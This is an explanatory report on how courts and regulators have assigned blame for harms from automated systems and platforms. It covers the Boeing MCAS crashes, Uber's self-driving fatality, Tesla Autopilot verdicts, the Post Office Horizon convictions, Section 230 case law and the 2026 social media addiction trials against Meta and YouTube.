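Most 737 pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. Boeing's engineers had designed it for rare high-speed conditions, then extended it to low speeds and made it about four times as powerful. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides what pilots must be taught. The group left MCAS out of its report, so the manuals didn't mention it. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet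 could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which said it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

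On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to the court's small role in supervising Boeing and to a diversity clause in the rules for choosing an independent monitor.

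The next deal, a non-prosecution agreement signed in May 2025, required no guilty plea. Boeing agreed to about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. It could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The department argued that a trial might end without any further punishment. Fourteen families opposed dropping the charge and more than 60 did not, according to Texas Lawbook. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he saw no legal basis for refusing, though he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (quoted in FlightGlobal).

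The families appealed and lost in the Fifth Circuit (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges held that victims have a right to be consulted about a prosecution, but not to have an appeal court review the decision to drop it. They also refused to consider whether the department had broken the law by negotiating the 2021 agreement without telling the families. They reasoned that Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that this gave companies a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

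A second victims' fund, of $444.5 million, was due to begin payments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Together, the two funds provide about $2.7 million for each person killed. Boeing has also settled most of the families' lawsuits. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in exchange for the families giving up punitive damages, so juries in the remaining cases have only had to decide how much it owes. In August 2026 one jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

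Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, who was one of the two technical pilots. His lawyers said he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much they had changed MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million in pension and shares.

The most expensive sanction was regulators' grounding of the MAX, which lasted 20 months in the United States. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, over 70 times the 2021 fine, mostly for compensating airlines and building aircraft more slowly. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares both sensors and activates only once, and Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft.

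### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, was behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, because the cars had been braking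 for false alarms. They had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. The software identified an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. After the delay, it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

This design relied on Vasquez to brake in an emergency. She was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Uber had no safety manager for the programme, rarely checked recordings of its drivers, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Five days before the crash, a manager had warned colleagues by email that the test cars were often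 in accidents.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She did not explain why in her short letter, and the NTSB did not release its findings on Uber's safety culture until eight months later. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

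Uber removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's system switched on and put two people in each car when it resumed testing. It sold the self-driving unit in December 2020.

### Tesla and the dropped phone

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. For years Tesla successfully argued that this made the driver responsible for any crash. Fortune (2023) reported that a California jury found for Tesla in a trial over a fatal crash, after the company said that the driver had been drinking and that nothing proved Autopilot was on.

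The case with the opposite outcome began in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured. Both families settled with McGee and then sued Tesla.

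The plaintiffs needed the car's record of the crash. Tesla said it had never received a complete copy, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found that it had possessed one. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs proved it. The car had uploaded the data within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its central database as well. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Within minutes, he found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but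 made it pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

The data showed the car detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from 116 feet. At 62 mph, those distances take 1.9 and 1.3 seconds to cover. The plaintiffs said the car should have warned McGee. Tesla said the same video proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla could have settled for $60 million before the trial (Fortune, 2025).

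It is hard to say how much the missing data contributed to this result. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a "significant impact". Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) thought the car itself mattered more, because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did little to check that they were paying attention.

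Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. One issue in the appeal is what counts as a design defect. The plaintiffs had said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that none of these was standard in 2019, and that under Florida law a product is judged by the technology of its day. It adds that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for more obstacles would cause more false alarms. The concern about false alarms is serious, since they were also why Uber's engineers delayed braking. But General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with the first two features since 2017. Its driver-assistance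 system worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

The other dispute is over the punitive damages. Florida, Georgia and Alabama have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit these damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

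Tesla has kept most other fatal cases from juries by settling them, unlike the cigarette makers, who did so by refusing to settle. In September 2026 it settled on confidential terms with the family of a driver whose Model S had hit a parked fire truck in California. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let claims about Elon Musk's public statements go ahead (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

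### The Post Office and Horizon

Sub-postmasters run local branches of the Post Office, a company owned by the British government, as independent contractors. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. English law allows private prosecutions, so the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. By 2015 courts had convicted roughly 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon, some of which were brought by other prosecutors.

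A change in the law of evidence made these cases easier for the Post Office to win. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical. Courts went back to presuming, as they had before, that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu held the error logs. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 in a civil case, could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court ruled against him and ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

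Fujitsu's engineers knew of bugs in Horizon and could alter branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. People convicted partly on the engineer's evidence did not learn of this advice until 2020. In July 2025 a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, found that Post Office staff, some of them senior, had known or should have known that Horizon could produce errors. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

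The Post Office suffered its first real defeat in a group action by 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Post Office had settled the case a few days earlier for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the investors who had funded the claim took most of it, which left about £20,000 for each claimant.

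The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, but progress was slow until a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry. That May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds of convictions without individual appeals. By late 2025 the compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion, at taxpayers' expense. Fujitsu told Parliament in January 2024 that it had a "moral obligation" to contribute, but two years later it had paid nothing.

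Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost the honour she had received from the Queen. Police said in 2025 that they had identified several suspects but did not expect trials before 2028. The legal presumption that computers work correctly remained in place after the convictions were overturned, and the government did not ask for evidence on reforming it until January 2025.

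### Who took the blame

| Case | What happened to the operators | What happened to the company | Time from the first harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | The pilots died | Fraud charge dropped; $944.5 million in two funds for families | Just over 2 years to the first agreement, 7 to the dismissal |
| Uber | Criminal conviction, probation | Not charged; private settlement | Under 2 weeks to settle, 5 years to the driver's plea |
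| Tesla | 67% of the fault; separate settlement | 33% of the fault; $243 million, under appeal | 6 years to the verdict |
| Post Office | About 1,000 convictions | Lost a civil case; the state pays most of the compensation | About 20 years to the judgment |

Elish's idea is that people blame an operator who had little control. This fits the sub-postmasters, who could neither see the fault nor correct it. Theirs is the most extreme of the four cases because they took the blame for thefts that had never happened.

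The pilots were blamed at first, though they too had little control. Muilenburg said in April 2019 that in some cases crews had not completely followed the correct procedures. But the Ethiopian crew had cut the power to the tail motor, as Boeing advised, and then could not move the tail by hand at that speed. The Fifth Circuit still attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes, but the pilots were unfamiliar with them because Boeing had deceived the FAA.

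The two drivers fit less well. Vasquez and McGee could both have prevented a death by watching the road, so it was reasonable to hold them partly responsible. Sometimes the driver is the main cause. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The problem in the Uber case is that only the driver was prosecuted, even though people lose concentration when they supervise a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had removed the second crew member and the backup brakes. A criminal court can't divide fault by percentage, as the Key Largo jury could. A prosecutor has to prove a crime against a particular defendant, which is easier when the defendant is a driver who was looking at a phone than when it is a company whose mistakes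 were spread across many employees.

Control of the evidence also affected whether companies were held to account. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and independent investigators read them, so Boeing could not blame the crews for long. The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled Horizon's records, and the wrongful convictions stood for up to two decades. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs got the data only because the police had kept the car's computer for five years and a hacker known as Greentheonly could read it. He says Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today.

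## Why were internet companies so hard to sue?

For most of the past 30 years, internet companies seldom had to defend their products on the evidence, as car and aircraft makers do, because a statutory immunity let judges dismiss claims early. That immunity, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) cites a study of federal decisions on the law up to September 2009, almost all of which came before trial. Many were rulings on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every allegation were true. Judges normally decide such motions before discovery, so plaintiffs who lost at this stage seldom saw the company's files.

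### Newspapers and newsstands

The online services of the early 1990s ran message boards, and courts had to decide whether to treat them like newspapers or like newsstands. A newspaper that prints a libel is as liable as the person who wrote it, while a newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe as a newsstand because it had no editorial control over what appeared on its forum. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a newspaper because it moderated its boards, deleting posts that were offensive or in "bad taste". The court therefore held Prodigy responsible for an allegedly libellous post that it had left up.

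After those two decisions, the safest policy for an online service was not to moderate at all. Congress wanted services to remove offensive material, especially where children might see it, and wrote Section 230 partly to overrule the Prodigy decision. Under its key sentence, in subsection (c)(1), no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, but it does not protect companies from federal criminal law, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, some claims over sex trafficking.

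Courts turned that sentence into a three-part test. They ask whether the defendant provides or uses an online service, whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else provided the information. If all three answers are yes, the claim fails. The first answer is nearly always yes, so most cases depend on the other two.

### What the immunity meant for victims

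In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts celebrating the attack, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran at his home number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement, but callers abused and threatened him. At their peak, the calls came about every two minutes. AOL took the advertisement down after he complained, but a similar one replaced it.

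Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a newsstand, and so was liable once he had told it about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The judges thought that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. They read the law as barring any claim over a publisher's traditional functions, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post. Most other appeals courts adopted this reading and applied it well beyond libel.

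Matthew Herrick ran into the same rule two decades later. In 2016 a former boyfriend began posting fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, and sent strangers to his home and workplace. Herrick said more than 1,000 men turned up. He and others complained to Grindr about 100 times, but he said he got only automatic replies. A rival app had managed to block the impersonator. Herrick sued Grindr, arguing that its lack of safety features was a product defect. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case because it saw the claim as an attempt to hold Grindr responsible for the ex-boyfriend's posts. Rulings like this left companies little reason to pay for even cheap precautions.

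The immunity's defenders argue that liability would do more harm than it prevented. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2023), a digital rights group, points out that YouTube users uploaded 500 hours of video every minute in 2022, too much for people to review in advance. Automated filters often remove lawful work by journalists, activists and artists, and many smaller sites could not afford even these and would close. Some evidence supports the defenders' argument. In 2018, Craigslist shut its whole personal advertisements section within days of Congress removing the immunity for some sex trafficking claims. The argument is strongest for claims like Zeran's, where a platform has to judge whether a post is unlawful. It is weaker for Herrick's, because Grindr could have tried to block one known abuser without removing anyone's lawful speech.

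### A defect in the app itself

Section 230 never covered what a company writes or does itself. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, let fair-housing claims proceed against a flat-sharing site that required users to disclose details such as their family status, because the site had helped to create the allegedly discriminatory listings. In 2016 the same court let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about rapists who used it to find victims. The company had learned of them from an outside source, and could have warned users without changing or removing any posts.

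The case that opened the way for design claims concerned Snapchat's speed filter, which printed a user's speed on a photo or video. On 28 May 2017, three young men aged 17 to 20 were driving in Wisconsin at up to 123 mph. One of them opened the filter minutes before the car hit a tree at about 113 mph and caught fire, killing all three. Snapchat awarded trophies without telling users how to earn them, and many suspected that a picture taken at 100 mph would earn one. Two of the families said that Snap, which owns Snapchat, should have known this from news reports, a petition and at least three earlier accidents. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving.

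The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Judge Wardlaw (2021) reasoned that the families were suing Snap as a manufacturer, which has a duty to design reasonably safe products. Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted. The families could use the photo as evidence of what the filter had encouraged, but they could not blame Snap for showing the young men other people's speeding photos. Snap removed the filter a few weeks after the ruling.

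In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) thought the decision would help few other plaintiffs. He found it more likely that Section 230 still applied whenever an alleged defect led to harmful content from other users, as happens in most lawsuits.

### Sorting the features

The federal litigation over children's use of social media tested that prediction. By late 2023 it included hundreds of claims by young people and their families against the owners of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. The companies said that Section 230 barred all the main claims, and the plaintiffs said it barred none. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions and asked, for each alleged design defect, whether the company could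 fix it without changing how it published other people's content.

| Section 230 did not block claims over | Section 230 blocked claims over |
|---|---|
| Missing tools for users to limit their own time | Missing default limits on how long or how often children use the app |
| Notifications about the company's own content, such as Snapchat awards | Notifications about other users' posts |
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers |
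| Filters that alter a user's appearance, and unlabelled filtered images | Short or disappearing posts |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Feeds that never end |
| Poor tools for reporting predators and child abuse material | Algorithms that choose posts to keep users engaged |

Some of these distinctions are subtle. A tool that lets a teenager set her own time limit still lets the company publish as much as it likes, while a default limit would make it publish less. The company could use better age checks to notify parents without keeping any child away from any post. Appearance filters can harm a girl who looks at her own altered face, even if she never posts the picture.

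The plaintiffs fought hardest over the algorithms. They argued that the companies had built them to maximise the time children spent, whatever the content, and so were "attention farming" and not publishing. Gonzalez Rogers replied that by this reasoning any website that made money by keeping its readers interested would lose its protection. Her ruling let the case continue but excluded two features central to the plaintiffs' account of addiction, the endless feed and the engagement algorithm. In that respect Goldman had been largely right. She later allowed some claims that the companies had failed to warn users of dangers, but said she doubted those claims would survive.

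State courts have been more willing to let such claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suits Go On in California State Court* (2023) reported that Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was handling similar cases in Los Angeles, had refused to let Section 230 block claims that the companies designed their apps to addict young people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) noted that the first of her cases to reach a verdict, in March 2026, concerned features such as endless scrolling. A plaintiff's chances therefore depended partly on which California court heard the case.

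### "Not a product" and "protected speech"

The companies had two further defences. One was that an app is a service, and product liability law covers only products, which traditionally means physical goods. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit applied that limit in a case about a mushroom encyclopedia. Two readers who relied on the book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book.

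Gonzalez Rogers again decided feature by feature, asking whether each one resembled something physical. Parental controls, for example, resemble the locks on medicine bottles. Kuhl decided that the apps were not products and dismissed the strict liability claims, but she let the negligence claims continue because a company can also be careless in providing a service. This made little difference to the plaintiffs in her court, since American courts in effect apply a negligence test to product design anyway. The EU has settled the question by statute, and its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product.

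The other defence was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Newspaper editors have a constitutional right to choose and arrange what they print, and the companies claimed the same right for their feeds. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this defence for most of the features that Section 230 did not protect, since adding parental controls or making accounts easier to delete would not change anyone's speech. She accepted it for the timing of notifications about the companies' own content, which Section 230 did not cover because no third party had written them.

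The Supreme Court strengthened this defence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws restricting how platforms moderate posts. A majority said that a platform is engaged in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do online.

### Who is speaking when an algorithm recommends a video?

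In 2023, the Supreme Court left undecided whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom Islamic State attackers killed in Paris in 2015, had sued Google because YouTube recommended the group's videos. In a companion case, relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. Both families relied on a law against aiding terrorism. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices unanimously held that the companies had not knowingly helped with the nightclub attack merely by hosting the group and running algorithms that treated its posts like any others. They then sent *Gonzalez v. Google* back to the lower court because that claim seemed to fail for the same reason. Even without Section 230 immunity, a plaintiff has to prove that the company broke some law.

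Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations. Nylah Anderson was ten when she died in 2021 attempting a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge in her feed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to rule against the company. The judges reasoned that if arranging a feed is the platform's own speech, then a recommendation is not information provided by somebody else, and Section 230 does not cover it.

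In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*, reached the opposite result. The plaintiff was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people a white supremacist murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She said Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court compared the algorithm to a newspaper editor choosing what goes on the front page, and held that Section 230 barred her claim. The reasoning in *Anderson* makes it risky for a company to claim both protections for the same feed, but so far only some courts have followed it.

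### The appeals of 2026

On 10 April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for the state in its case over Instagram. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the judges found that the alleged harm came from how the platform works, not from the information on it. The state had complained about endless scrolling and autoplay, both of which Gonzalez Rogers had excluded from the federal cases.

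Meta had also appealed against Gonzalez Rogers's rulings in the cases brought by states, school districts and local governments. A defendant in federal court must normally wait until a case is over to appeal, unless the appeal concerns immunity from suit, which is a right not to face a trial at all. On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, three Ninth Circuit judges held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. They admitted that their court had used the word "immunity" loosely. They dismissed the appeal without deciding whether Gonzalez Rogers had sorted the features correctly.

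EFF called the result absurd, pointing out that in 2008 a larger panel of the same court had described Section 230 as protection from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability. Those battles are expensive, particularly for a small forum that cannot afford a year of discovery. A service in the Ninth Circuit can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the start, but it no longer has an automatic right to appeal at once if the judge refuses. Plaintiffs with a plausible design claim therefore have a much better chance of seeing the company's documents.

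### The law in December 2026

Section 230 still defeats many claims. In March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a class action over investment scams advertised on Meta's platforms. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads. It is an open question whether the immunity also covers text that a chatbot writes.

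Members of both parties in Congress want to end Section 230. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal it two years after the bill became law, a delay meant to force the companies to negotiate over a replacement. Campaign groups oppose such "sunset" proposals, which Fight for the Future's *Bad Internet Bills* describes as a threat to free speech, and none has become law. The House passed a narrower bill on children's online safety in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) noted that the Senate had a competing measure.

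Juries have to apply the distinction between design and content. Gonzalez Rogers planned to tell jurors in the first federal trial that they could not find a company liable for what users had posted, but the companies avoided the trial by settling (Daily Journal, *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*, 2026). Meta says the distinction does not hold up in practice. In June 2026 it asked the Los Angeles court to overturn the March verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Varona, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The argument has some force, because an endless feed with no content would addict nobody. But the Ninth Circuit considered a version of it in *Lemmon*. Wardlaw observed that Snap would not exist without its users' posts, and held that this did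 not excuse the company from designing a reasonably safe product.

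## What did the social media trials of 2026 decide?

In March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta over harm to children. On 24 March, jurors in Santa Fe decided that the company had misled New Mexicans about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. The next day, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms carelessly and harmed one young woman. A New Mexico judge added a broader ruling in August. The companies settled nearly every other children's case that came close to a verdict, so the courts have decided only a few of the many lawsuits.

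### From leaked research to thousands of lawsuits

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published a series of articles based on Facebook's internal documents. On a 2019 slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In October, Frances Haugen, the former product manager who had copied the documents, told a Senate subcommittee that the company put profit ahead of children's safety. The company replied that the newspaper had misrepresented its research.

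Families began to sue in 2022, and school districts followed. In *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Ortutay (2026) traces the states' federal suit, which Meta settled in August 2026, to the same newspaper reports. A second insider, Arturo Béjar, testified to the Senate in November 2023. He had run a user-protection team at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. He described an internal survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. He also said executives had not acted on his warnings.

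The federal cases went to Judge Gonzalez Rogers and the California state cases to Judge Kuhl, whose first bellwether trial began early in 2026.

### The trial of K.G.M.

The plaintiff, K.G.M., whose lawyers called her Kaley, was 20 at trial. She started using YouTube at 6. She joined Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), or at 9, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts got. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, while comparing herself with others and altering her selfies with beauty filters.

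Her lawyers blamed those filters, as well as the endless feed, autoplay and constant notifications, and compared the result to a "digital casino". TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

The lawyers used Meta's internal documents to show that the company wanted users as young as Kaley had been. In one, an employee wrote that to succeed with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, children aged 11 were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to a rival app. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that made them feel bad. His question is a weak answer to a claim of addiction, since people can keep using an addictive product even when it makes them feel bad.

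The companies focused on causation. They pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. They also said that no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness. YouTube added that it was a streaming service, not social media.

The *Verdict Form* for Meta listed two grounds for liability, negligence in designing or operating its platform and failure to warn of a danger when a reasonable company would have. On either ground, jurors also had to find that Meta's failure was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley. In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The jury could therefore believe everything the companies said about her home life and still find against them.

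The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, Fortune reported. Good Morning America reported that the jurors answered yes to every question on negligence and warnings, by ten votes to two each time. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury set compensation at $3 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, which allowed punitive damages, and added $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

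Meta's total of $4.2 million was about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The verdict mattered more as a guide to the value of other claims. If each of the roughly 2,000 related lawsuits were worth $6 million, the total would be $12 billion. The DuPont cases are a reason to expect less, because their average settlement was far below the smallest trial award.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages, and that she held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the companies. Meta appealed in July, and Google had said in March that it would appeal too.

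### New Mexico's penalty

New Mexico's case was mainly about sexual predators. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that investigators from the state's Department of Justice went undercover on Meta's platforms. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The court split the case in two. A jury would decide whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and then a judge would decide whether its platforms were a public nuisance.

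New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the evidence from both phases. In 2019, Meta employees reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who win children's trust in order to abuse them. In 2020, another employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the contacts between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Béjar testified that the software was very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest was little girls.

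The jury took less than a day to reach a verdict. To count the violations, it had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used them if it had. It chose 75,000 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. For comparison, an average of about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. The state did not have to show that any particular one of the 75,000 had become ill or met a predator, so its case was much easier to prove than Kaley's.

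### A polluting factory

Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May. Meta argued that a court can order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the existing damage, but cannot close the factory or make its owner pay for unrelated health problems. In his decision of 6 August, Biedscheid accepted the analogy, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its output, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

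Meta said its apps were private services, so no public right was at stake. Biedscheid replied that the damage spread to schools, hospitals and the police. One assistant principal had described a pupil who skipped class and hid in the bathroom while someone was exploiting her online. Biedscheid also held that a nuisance need not involve land, citing a 1940 New Mexico decision that treated the unskilled practice of medicine as a public nuisance. Courts in other states have resisted extending the doctrine to ordinary products. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers.

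Meta also argued that children in New Mexico had many other troubles, and that they used YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. Biedscheid agreed with both points but still held Meta liable because it had contributed substantially to the crisis. He relied partly on a California case in which paint companies had to pay for removing lead paint from homes. He also borrowed a rule from injury law that a defendant who hurts an unusually fragile person must pay for the full injury.

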